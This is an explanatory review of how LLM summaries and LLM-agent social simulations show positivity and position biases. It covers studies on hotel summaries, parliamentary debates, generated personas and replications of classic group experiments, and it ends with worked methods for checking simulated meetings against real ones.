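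When models edit a text instead of shortening it, they may add emotion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that LLM edits to student essays increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while people's own revisions changed these counts little. Huber and Niklaus used essays from the same collection, but the English texts became less positive according to their sentiment classifier, so more positive words evidently don't guarantee a more positive text. Short German arguments became much more positive.

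### Hotels and shoppers

The clearest report of positivity bias in summaries is *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026), which compares TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 US hotels with 96,630 customer reviews. The average VADER sentiment score was 0.94 for the summaries and 0.71 for the reviews. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where shoppers most need accurate information.

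Part of this gap comes from comparing one summary with an average of many reviews. VADER converts each text's total to a score between −1 and 1. Suppose nine in ten reviews have a total of 8 and the tenth has a total of −8. The reviews then score 0.90 or −0.90, with an average of 0.72. A summary of the same length, with positive and negative words in the same proportions as the reviews combined, would have a total of 6.4 and score 0.86. If only seven in ten reviews were positive, the average would be 0.36 and the summary would score 0.64. The summary is fair in both cases but scores higher than the average of the reviews, and the gap is wider for the less popular hotel.

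Quan and Shen's result may still reflect a real bias, since 0.94 is very high. A good check would be to score a random selection of review sentences for each hotel, matched in total length to the summary. Even if this confirmed a bias, it might come from the instructions TripAdvisor gave the model.

Readers respond to overly positive summaries. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by Alessa's team in which 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. But the team had chosen examples with extreme changes in framing. In the main experiment, only about 4% of summaries gave a positive framing to a negative or neutral review, so the 32-point difference doesn't apply to summaries in general.

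### Does the opening get too much weight?

The primacy score has a more basic weakness than the framing-change score. When people put the main point first, as they often do, a good summary should resemble the opening. Alessa and colleagues argue that every part of an interview or review matters equally, but a summary has to leave something out.

One of their tests suggests that content explains some of the primacy score. They shuffled the sentences of each review before Llama 3 8B summarised it, and the score rose from 7.0% to 11.5%. If they compared these summaries with the thirds of the original text, as their definition implies, position in the prompt can't explain this score, so the original openings must have contained more of what belongs in a summary.

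The threshold of 0.05 is also arbitrary. When peer reviewers of a revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), asked about it, the researchers called it a "simple heuristic". They also tested two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B, whose primacy scores ranged from 13.0% to 23.7%. Including them raised the averages in the published paper by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) to 10.12% for primacy and 26.42% for changed framing.

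The primacy scores may exaggerate how much more the newer models favour openings. On reviews, Gemma scored 23.7% and GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.6%, but Gemma's summaries were on average only 0.028 closer to the first third than to the middle, compared with 0.022 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A small change in the average can push many summaries over a fixed threshold.

Another reviewer objected that the study had no human-written summaries. The researchers answered that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. This argument is reasonable for a company deciding whether to use a summariser, but it doesn't show that models favour openings more than people do.

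*ARC* (2025) compares models' summaries with human ones. All the models it tested covered the beginning and end of a document better than the middle, most clearly in legal cases. Human summaries of those cases followed a different pattern, which is evidence of bias in the models. But in the other collection of documents, human summaries followed much the same pattern as the models'. How researchers match a summary to its source also matters. In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies relied heavily on matching runs of words, which can miss passages that a summary has rephrased.

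Moving the same text to different positions separates the effect of position from the importance of what openings usually contain. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Articles of every stance were closer in meaning to the summary when they came first, scoring 0.021 to 0.038 higher on *BERTScore*, a measure that matches words by their embeddings. Scores for second and third place were about equal.

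This is good evidence of a modest primacy effect. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in BERTScore and made no clear difference to word overlap or factual consistency.

### Debates with many speakers

Transcripts are harder to summarise than sets of articles, because the summary also has to record who said what. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025) report in *PoSum-Bench* that models summarising conversations often overemphasise the beginning or end and neglect the middle. A summary of a simulated town meeting could therefore omit an objection that an agent raised halfway through.

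Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, measured how well summaries represent each speaker in a debate. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model, given only the summary, reconstructed what each speaker had said, and the researchers used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with the original speech. Speakers missing from the summary scored zero. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of the reconstructions accurate and complete.

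The two Claude models represented early speakers best, while the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 favoured early speakers only slightly. All five models summarised the same parliamentary debates, so the content can't explain why they favoured different ends, though debates may well open and close with important speeches. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on this bias.

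### Summarising in pieces

A more promising remedy is to split the text so that the model handles one part at a time. Alessa and colleagues had models summarise each third of a text separately, at about the same length, and then combined the three summaries. With Llama 3 8B on reviews, the average similarity to the three parts rose from 0.843 to 0.910, but the primacy score also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

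All 15 methods that the researchers tried with this model raised its primacy score, so the higher score may not mean that summarising by thirds failed. Even an instruction to be unbiased and cover the whole text raised it to 22.9%. The original summaries therefore probably differed from all the others in some way, such as length, that affects the score. Summarising by thirds gave lower primacy scores than the instruction alone on both reviews and interviews (9.0% against 19.7% on interviews). But it changed the framing of interviews more often than the original method did (26.6% against 21.9%).

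Cunningham and colleagues divided the debates by speech instead of by length. In one method, the model summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then merged these into a summary of the debate. A second method added a step in between, in which the model summarised all the issues together, then all the positions, and so on. The researchers' fitted regression implies these BERTScores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate:

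| Model and method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, by speech | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, by speech and theme | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, by speech | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5, by speech and theme | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4, whole debate at once | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
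| Phi-4, by speech | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, by speech and theme | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Summarising each speech first was enough for GPT-5, but it barely helped Claude Sonnet 4 and greatly increased Phi-4's preference for late speakers, probably because the model still had to merge a long list of summaries in speaking order. Grouping the summaries by theme broke up that order and made the scores much more even. For Claude, some of the gain for middle speakers came from lower scores for early ones.

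The summaries were still unfair in some respects after their coverage of the debate became more even. The Claude models represented left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties. Phi-4 did too, but this could be measured only after the new methods reduced the number of speakers it left out.

*ThreadSumm* (2026) reports even coverage with a different multi-step method for online discussions with nested replies. In one example, its summary missed 6 of 62 sentences, scattered through the discussion. Six omissions are too few to rule out a moderate position effect.

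Researchers could use a model to compare the outputs of two summarising methods, but the order of the outputs can affect its choice as well. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

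## When simulated agreement hides a real effect

Even a fair summary covers only what the agents wrote, while researchers usually want to learn about people, such as how they will vote in an election or whether a new rule would make a group more cooperative. Biased agents can still give a useful answer when a researcher compares two conditions, because some errors cancel out. Other errors can hide a real difference between the conditions.

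### Personas and a Democratic landslide

Simulating a whole population takes thousands of personas. Census data can supply each person's age, sex, race and state, but not what the person cares about, so researchers often have a model write the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They drew 1,000 sets of census facts for each US state and had six open models add varying amounts of detail, which produced about a million personas:

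| Persona type | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Census only | Nothing |
| Objective | Facts such as income and occupation, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective | The same facts, plus open-ended entries such as political affiliation and hobbies |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person |

A model then read each persona separately and chose that person's answer to a multiple-choice question. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast their votes in the 2024 presidential election, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. As the model wrote more of each persona, the forecast moved towards the Democrats until it had them winning every state, including Wyoming, where Donald Trump won more than 70% of the vote. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections shifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training. Prompts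 that asked for neutrality made no substantial difference.

The personas also became more positive as the models wrote more. The descriptive personas scored clearly the most positive on TextBlob, a sentiment-scoring tool. They prominently featured words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and Li and colleagues noticed a lack of words about hardship.

Some of this rise was inevitable. A list of census facts contains hardly any emotional words, so almost any friendly description will score higher. Real people might also describe themselves kindly, and the study had no human self-descriptions for comparison. The missing hardships are better evidence of a positivity bias, because a realistic sample of 1,000 people from one state would include many who are ill, in debt or out of work.

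Positive tone and political skew increased together, but that doesn't mean one caused the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the upbeat, emotional descriptions skewed the answers, especially on social issues. A more direct explanation is that the model filled in the subjective personas' political affiliation. If it wrote "Democrat" too often, the forecast would lean Democratic even if the descriptions were gloomy. Some of the words the researchers point out, such as "family", "proud" and "heritage", would also suit a Republican at least as well as a Democrat.

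The model that casts the votes may also have its own political leaning. Li and colleagues found that most models leaned left, but Yi-34B Chat leaned strongly right when it simulated the 2020 election. To separate tone from politics, researchers could fix the personas' party affiliations at their real frequencies and change only the tone, for example by giving some personas a debt or an illness.

The drift also affected questions with little connection to elections. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, a liberal arts degree over one in science or engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the way a persona is written affects its answers, but not which version is most accurate. A carmaker that used only descriptive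 personas could still overestimate demand for its electric models.

### Agreeing, or only sounding alike

Realistic personas wouldn't guarantee realistic conversations. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) ran 362 debates on topics from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. An "evidence-driven analyst" agent debated a "values-focused ethicist" agent, and a third, neutral agent moderated. The debaters all ran on one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and were not told to reach a consensus. After three rounds, their final positions had an average convergence score of 0.880.

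The 0.880 score is the cosine similarity between the two final statements, which can be high even when they take opposite sides, so it doesn't by itself show that the agents nearly agreed. Two agents running on the same model would probably also write in a similar style. The score would be more informative if Reza had compared it with the similarity between the agents' positions before the debate, or between those of two people who had debated the same topic.

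Debates of seven rounds reached 0.892. Reza takes this as evidence that agreement deepens with discussion, but the increase of 0.012 is about a seventh of the standard deviation between debates. Reza also reports that agreement was equally robust on contentious topics, but the test compared how widely the scores varied, and two sets of debates can vary equally while having different averages.

In a second experiment, Reza told both agents to be contrarian and ran them on a different model, gpt-oss-20B. With a neutral moderator, their similarity scores varied widely, and many debates ended with low or moderate scores. A moderator told to build consensus raised the scores. Since both the model and the personas changed between experiments, it's unclear which made the second pair of agents harder to reconcile.

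Researchers can check whether agents really agree by first asking for their opinions in private. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) had agents rate statements such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 (absolute disagreement) to 5 (absolute agreement). They then paired the agents to discuss the same statement for up to five turns each. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated how much the two agreed, also from 1 to 5.

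When Gemma 3 12B played the agents, their private opinions clearly affected how much they agreed. Average agreement was 3.76 for pairs that had given the same rating and 1.90 for pairs that had given opposite ones. But agreement also depended on which opinion they shared. Pairs that both strongly agreed with the statement averaged 4.8, while pairs that both strongly disagreed with it averaged 2.6. Mooney and colleagues tested nine models with up to 12 billion parameters, and pairs with a shared dislike did not reliably agree more than pairs with different opinions in any of them.

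If agents really behaved like this, a simulated meeting of residents who all opposed a road closure would look divided. But the printed conversations suggest that the low agreement scores came at least partly from the judge. In one, two agents who dislike spring discuss whether it is better than fall. The first says that fall is the best, and the second says that spring is "just muddy and full of sneezes". They agree, but the judge scored their agreement at 2 after every turn. It gave a 1 to two agents who both opposed immigration.

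Another pair, who both preferred mountains to beaches, ended with a 5. These two praised the mountains directly, whereas the agents in the other pairs mostly answered "no" to the opening question. The judge may have mistaken disagreement with the statement for disagreement between the speakers. All nine models had the same judge, so the judge could account for most of their shared failure. Mooney and colleagues could check this by reversing the statements, so that agents who dislike spring would agree that fall is better.

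The agents also sometimes agreed too much. When Mooney and colleagues gave both agents firm opinions, average agreement between pairs with opposite ratings rose by 0.20, although it should have fallen. Among those pairs, the ones that had described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most. These scores come from the same judge and may have similar errors.

In one simulation, an agent had privately given the highest rating to the statement that beaches are better than mountains. After its partner praised the mountains, it said that it liked both but that the mountains were "more my thing". Anyone who read only the conversation would think the two had agreed from the start. The agent may have given way to its partner, or it may never have had a stable preference. Asking it the same question in a conversation with no partner would help distinguish these explanations.

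### How an effect of one half becomes zero

Simulated customers who are too easy to serve inflate a success rate. Many experiments instead measure a *treatment effect*, the difference in an outcome caused by changing one condition, such as letting group members punish those who don't contribute. If a bias raises the outcome by the same amount in both conditions, the treatment effect stays the same.

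*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the bias doesn't cancel out. In it, people cooperate only if they believe that cooperation is beneficial. A quarter of them believe this without the treatment and three quarters with it, so the treatment effect on cooperation is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The agents have the same beliefs in the same proportions, so a survey of their beliefs would not reveal the problem. But preference training has made them cooperate whatever they believe, so their cooperation rate is 1 in both conditions and the effect is 0.

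The bias doesn't have to be this extreme to hide an effect. If a share *s* of the agents always cooperate and the rest behave like people, then

simulated effect = (1 − *s*) × human effect.

The table adds two invented cases to the original example:

| Who takes part | Cooperation without treatment | Cooperation with treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Agents who always cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
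| Agents of whom 80% always cooperate | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Agents whose rate is 0.20 too high in both conditions | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last two groups cooperate equally often with the treatment, but only one gives the right effect. A researcher who compared agents with people only under treatment couldn't tell which group gives the wrong effect.

### Twelve readers who upvote everything

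Zheng and colleagues found a case much like this when they simulated an experiment on online ratings. Twelve agents read a comment about extending library hours during exams, one after another. Each saw the comment's current score and could upvote it, downvote it or abstain. The researchers changed only the score at the start:

| Starting score | Agents who upvoted | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 12 | 12 |
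| +1 | 12 of 12 | 13 |
| −1 | 12 of 12 | 11 |

The final scores differ only because the starting scores did. Someone unfamiliar with the human research might conclude that an early vote doesn't influence later readers.

People do respond to an early vote. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran the original experiment on a real news website. According to MIT News, they randomly changed the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Readers tended to correct ratings that the researchers had lowered, so the effect was asymmetrical.

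The readers of that site were already inclined to upvote, but the rate could still rise. A 32% increase is possible only if no more than about 76% of readers would have upvoted anyway (1 / 1.32). When all the agents upvote, an early vote can't produce any increase, even if the model predicts, as it did in this example, that an initial upvote would lead to more upvotes.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model upvoted because training had taught it to please users. They didn't test this, and the choice of comment could also explain the upvotes. Few students would object to longer library hours during exams, while the comments on the news site must have included many that annoyed people. A simulation with a more divisive comment would show whether the agents upvote everything or only suggestions that almost anyone would like.

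Zheng and colleagues ran the experiment with eight models and five groups of agents per model, for a total of 40 runs. In 30 of them, the starting vote made no difference to the share of upvotes. It moved the share in the same direction as it does in people in five runs, and in the opposite direction in the other five.

### Thirty classic experiments

The upvote experiment is one of 30 in REFLEX, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from well-known studies of human groups. The agents have profiles based on real answers to a personality survey. They see only what a participant in their position would see, and they act by making choices such as how much money to contribute. For comparison, the researchers also described each experiment to the models and asked them to predict the direction of the effect without running a simulation.

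The score for both tasks is

net directional score = share of results in the human direction − share in the opposite direction.

It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing at random would give about 0. GLM-5.3 did best at both tasks:

| GLM-5.3 | Human direction | No effect | Opposite direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | 92.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 0.847 |
| Simulating the experiment | 66.0% | 13.3% | 20.7% | 0.453 |

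All eight models scored lower at simulating than at predicting. Seven of them scored between 0.140 and 0.307 in the simulations, so a researcher who trusted those simulations would often have reached the opposite conclusion to that of the human study.

A model could do well on the prediction task without understanding the experiments, just by generally predicting that interventions work. The expected effect is an increase in 27 of the 30 experiments, so a model that always predicted an increase would be right 27 times and wrong three times, for a score of 0.8. Only GLM-5.3 beat that score, and Claude Sonnet 5 equalled it. These classic studies may also have been in the models' training data. The gap between the two tasks may therefore be weaker evidence about understanding than Zheng and colleagues suggest, but the simulation scores are low in any case.

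The researchers ruled out one explanation for the low scores, that the simulated environments made the right results impossible. They gave GLM-5.3 full information about how each environment worked and had it write fixed rules for the agents. Agents that followed these rules scored 0.853.

Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the instruction that told GLM-5.3's agents to act as participants, and the simulation score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording. That range is almost as large as the gap between simulating and predicting. Giving the agents the model's own prediction of the result raised the score only from 0.453 to 0.520, which could easily be chance. Doubling the number of agents also gave 0.520, with even more uncertainty.

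Simulations matched people less often when more steps lay between the treatment and the outcome. Zheng and colleagues call this a *bias cascade*, in which small errors in individual behaviour grow as agents respond to one another. The pattern is a correlation across 30 experiments that the researchers sorted by hand into four levels of complexity, and it has clear exceptions. The upvote experiment failed even though it was at the simplest level. An experiment at the most complex level, on group problem-solving with breaks in communication, matched the direction of the human result in every run.

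### When agents are too selfish

Positivity bias can't explain most of these failures. In one experiment, the agents hid an effect by being too greedy, rather than too generous like the upvoting agents. The experiment tested whether people take less from a shared resource when others can see how much each person takes. On average, the agents used up about two thirds of the stock in the first round, and only 4% to 5% was left after the second. With almost nothing left to protect in either condition, the final difference between them was zero.

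Agents in another game behaved much more like people. Each could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone, and in one condition they could also pay to punish others. In a run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, contributions without punishment fell from 46% to zero over five rounds. With punishment, they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there. Across all models, punishment raised contributions in 36 of the 40 runs, as it does with people, and had no effect in the other four. These agents clearly weren't always cooperative, and their low contributions without punishment left room for punishment to raise them.

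A simulation can also go wrong when every agent's choices look realistic on their own. Zheng and colleagues imagine two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first player always repeats their first choice. In the control condition, the second player can't see that choice and repeats their own, so the two match half the time. In the treatment condition, the second player sees the first player's choice. Suppose people copy it and agents do the opposite. People then always match and agents never do, so the treatment changes the match rate by +1/2 for people and −1/2 for agents. Both people and agents choose 1 half the time in every round and condition, so checking their individual choices would reveal no difference.

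Agreeable agents would exaggerate the effect here. Suppose that real people copy the other player only 20% of the time and otherwise repeat their own choice. They would match 60% of the time in the treatment condition (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so the effect is 0.1. Agents who always copy would give an effect of 0.5, which is five times too large. Agreeableness hides an effect when it leads agents to do the same thing in both conditions, but exaggerates the effect when only the treatment gives them someone to agree with.

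### When simulated samples do predict people

There is good evidence that simulations can predict treatment effects in some experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how different people would respond to the same materials, then compared its average answers between conditions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and predicted them at least as well as people did. Memory of published results can't fully explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that hadn't been published when GPT-4's training data ended.

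A high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size. If a model doubled every effect, the correlation would still be perfect. Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version of this study published in *Nature*, GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. The model was much better at ranking treatments than at predicting how well they would work. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

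Training on human data can improve such simulations. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual answers from earlier experiments. Their data covered 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. In studies it hadn't seen, the best model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than before this training. But a closer match to people's answers doesn't guarantee a more accurate treatment effect, as the cooperation table shows.

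*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) came closer to testing a conversation. In the study, 1,100 people chatted with a bot and then made a choice, such as how to divide a road-safety budget. Some saw one option described as the current arrangement. People often prefer an option for that reason alone, which is called *status quo bias*. For example, 51% chose to spend 60% of the budget on car safety when that was the current policy, compared with 14% when the current policy was an even split.

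GPT-4.1 then received each person's demographic details and the chat up to the choice, and made the choice in that person's place. The table shows the size of the status quo bias after a simple chat, measured by Cohen's *h*, which compares two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14:

| Choice | People | Told it is a participant | Told to answer naturally, as a human | Told to be prone to biases |
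|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road-safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

With the first two prompts, the model showed a clear bias in the same two choices as people and little or no bias in the third. But its bias in the choice of job was about six times as large as people's. This may be partly because the researchers had set the randomness of the output to its minimum. At that setting, a model that gives "stay" a probability of 60% will output "stay" every time, so a slight preference can look unanimous. Telling the model to be prone to biases produced a huge effect even where people had shown almost none. GPT-5, a newer model, matched people less well than GPT-4.1 with the first two prompts.

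The chats contributed little to the model's predictions about individuals. When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's messages with random text, the model's accuracy fell only slightly. The model seems to have learned how people in general respond to such a choice.

In the successful simulations of treatment effects, each simulated person read fixed material and answered alone, and the researchers averaged many such answers. No agent read another agent's reply, so an agreeable remark couldn't influence the next speaker and an early one couldn't set the subject for the rest. The materials also came from experiments with real participants, so the researchers could check the simulated results against human ones. Even for isolated answers, *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated samples as sometimes accurate but unreliable, and it mainly studies how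 to use a model's predictions alongside human data.

Models also have more trouble when one condition changes the effect of another, which statisticians call an *interaction*. *The AI interviewer* reports that when GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In the high-street example, simulated residents might correctly predict which of two leaflets would win more support for the closure. They are much less likely to get an interaction right, such as whether the better leaflet still helps when the shop owner speaks before the teacher.

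## How to test simulated conversations, and what reduces the biases

To test simulated conversations for either bias, researchers need comparable human ones. Suppose a council wants to know whether residents would vote to close the high street on Saturdays. A researcher simulates 1,000 meetings, each with five residents, thirty turns and a final vote, and 600 end in a vote for the closure. She also records 100 real meetings about the same plan, and 40 end in a vote for it. These numbers are invented.

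The simulated share is 0.20 higher than the real share. With only 100 real meetings, that difference has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so the true bias is probably between 0.10 and 0.30.

### Comparing the tone

The real and simulated meetings should match in topic, group size and number of turns. The turns should also be about equally long, since length alone can raise a VADER score.

The researcher then needs two sentiment measures with different weaknesses. A count of positive and negative words is easy to check but misreads indirect complaints. A trained classifier handles whole sentences better, but its errors are harder to spot. People should also read a random sample of turns, without knowing which came from agents, and mark each turn that gives a reason against the plan.

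| | Real meetings | Simulated meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative words, per 100 words | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Average classifier score, from −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Turns with an objection | 20% | 9% |
| Meetings with no objection at all | 3% | 35% |

The agents are more positive by both sentiment measures and in the readers' judgment. If every simulated turn had an independent 9% chance of containing an objection, only about 6% of thirty-turn meetings would have none (0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06). The last row shows that 35% have none, so the missing objections are concentrated in certain meetings. The researcher should look for what those meetings have in common, such as a first speaker who likes the plan.

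### Reversing the order

To measure the effect of order, she runs each group of five personas four times. Either the teacher, who supports the closure, speaks first and the shop owner, who opposes it, speaks last, or the order is reversed. The opening topic is either musicians or deliveries. With 250 groups, this makes 1,000 meetings, and these are the shares that back the closure:

| | Musicians first | Deliveries first | Average |
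|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher first | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| Shop owner first | 58% | 46% | 52% |
| **Average** | **66%** | **54%** | **60%** |

The position effect is half the difference between the two orders, because each order moves the result that far from their average. It is (68 − 52) / 2 = 8 points for speakers and (66 − 54) / 2 = 6 points for topics. If the researcher had run only the version in which the teacher opens with musicians, she would have reported 74%.

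Reversing the speaking order compares first place with last place, so it can't show which of the two matters. Rotating the speakers through all five positions would separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of speaking last.

Speaking order may affect people too. Suppose a supporter opened half of the real meetings and an opponent opened the other half, and 44% of the first group and 36% of the second backed the closure. The human position effect is then 4 points, with a margin of about ±10. The agents' effect is 8 points, with a margin of only about ±3, but the human margin is too wide for the researcher to tell whether order affects agents more than people. She would need more real meetings to find out.

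Averaging the four versions balances out the order effects but leaves the share at 60%, still 20 points above the human one.

A researcher should repeat the test whenever she changes the model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether agents on a simulated social network, like people, are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly. Each agent read five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed at a random position, and then rated that claim and three new ones. The researchers ran each of ten sets of surrounding posts three times. They also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment to check whether repetition affected belief in particular.

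Each of the four models responded differently to repetition. It made Gemma 3 4B rate claims as truer and made Qwen2.5 7B raise all its ratings. GPT-5 nano's truth ratings didn't change. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated claims as slightly truer but lower in other respects.

### Opening with a complaint

A simulated meeting may be cheerful because the agents are always cheerful or because they follow a cheerful opening. To separate these causes, a researcher can script two opening remarks, praise that scores 0.6 for tone and a complaint that scores −0.6. She uses both in real and simulated meetings and measures the average tone of the remaining turns. For each kind of meeting, the average of the results for the two openings is the fixed tone, and half their difference is the effect of the opening.

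| | After praise | After a complaint | Fixed tone | Effect of the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The agents | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Agents that only follow the opening | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The two kinds of agent look identical after praise. The complaint shows that the agents in this example have a fixed positive tone and respond to the opening less than people do, so making them more independent of the first speaker would make them less realistic.

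The transcript may not show when an agent changes its mind. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can ask an agent a question without adding the question or answer to its memory. The researcher could use this to ask the shop owner for his vote after every turn. If he votes against the closure until the teacher speaks and for it immediately afterwards, his agreeable reply reflects a changed vote, but if his vote stays the same, he is only being polite.

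### Why more runs don't help

The error of a simulated average has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / *n*,

where *n* is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. A yes-or-no vote that is close to even has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. With a bias of 0.20, the errors are:

| Runs | Bias² | Variance / *n* | Expected squared error | 95% margin |
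|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.065 | ±0.31 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.00025 | 0.04025 | ±0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0000025 | 0.0400025 | ±0.003 |

After 1,000 runs, the researcher would report that between 57% and 63% of meetings back the closure, when the human figure is 40%. Ten runs would have given her an interval wide enough to include 40%. A random sample of real meetings gives an unbiased estimate, so six real meetings would be about as accurate as the thousand simulated ones. Their expected squared error would be about 0.042 (0.25 / 6), compared with about 0.04 for the simulation.

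*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses this problem with a method for choosing the number of runs. It starts with survey questions that people have already answered and computes a confidence interval from the first *k* simulated answers to each. It then finds the largest *k* at which the intervals still include the human result about as often as they should. For a similar new question, a researcher should use at most that many simulated answers.

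By a related estimate, GPT-4o's simulated answers to opinion questions were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. For pupils' answers to maths questions, no model's figure was much more than 20. These figures apply only to questions like the ones used to calculate them, and a simulated conversation can go wrong in ways that a simulated survey can't.

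Agents that are too similar make the problem worse, because the margin of error also shrinks when answers vary less. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) treats low variance as a more critical failure when the average is wrong. If the average is right, a simulation with too little variety may still show something about the group as a whole.

### When the bias cancels

The council may care less about the exact vote than about whether an offer of free deliveries would change it. In that comparison,

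simulated effect = human effect + (bias with the offer − bias without it).

As in the cooperation example, a bias that is the same in both conditions cancels. The table also shows two cases in which it doesn't, with the share of meetings that back the closure before and after the offer:

| | People | Agents | Human effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias in both conditions | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
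| Agents reach the ceiling | 0.40 → 0.90 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Good news makes agents even more positive | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.60 → 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At the ceiling, the bias falls to 0.10, so the offer looks less effective than it is. In the last case, the bias grows to 0.30, so the offer looks more effective than it is. The researcher can't tell which case applies using only the simulated results, so she needs real meetings both with and without the offer.

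Even small errors can matter if they differ between conditions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that used them in place of human labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The researcher should also test a change that doesn't affect people, such as printing the leaflet on different paper, because a simulation that finds an effect almost everywhere will confirm most hypotheses, whether or not they are true. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication study in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

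### Rewording the question

Much of the work on reducing positivity is about surveys, where social desirability bias is easy to measure. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha and colleagues gave models from four companies a standard 100-question personality test. When the models answered many questions at once, they described themselves as more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic.

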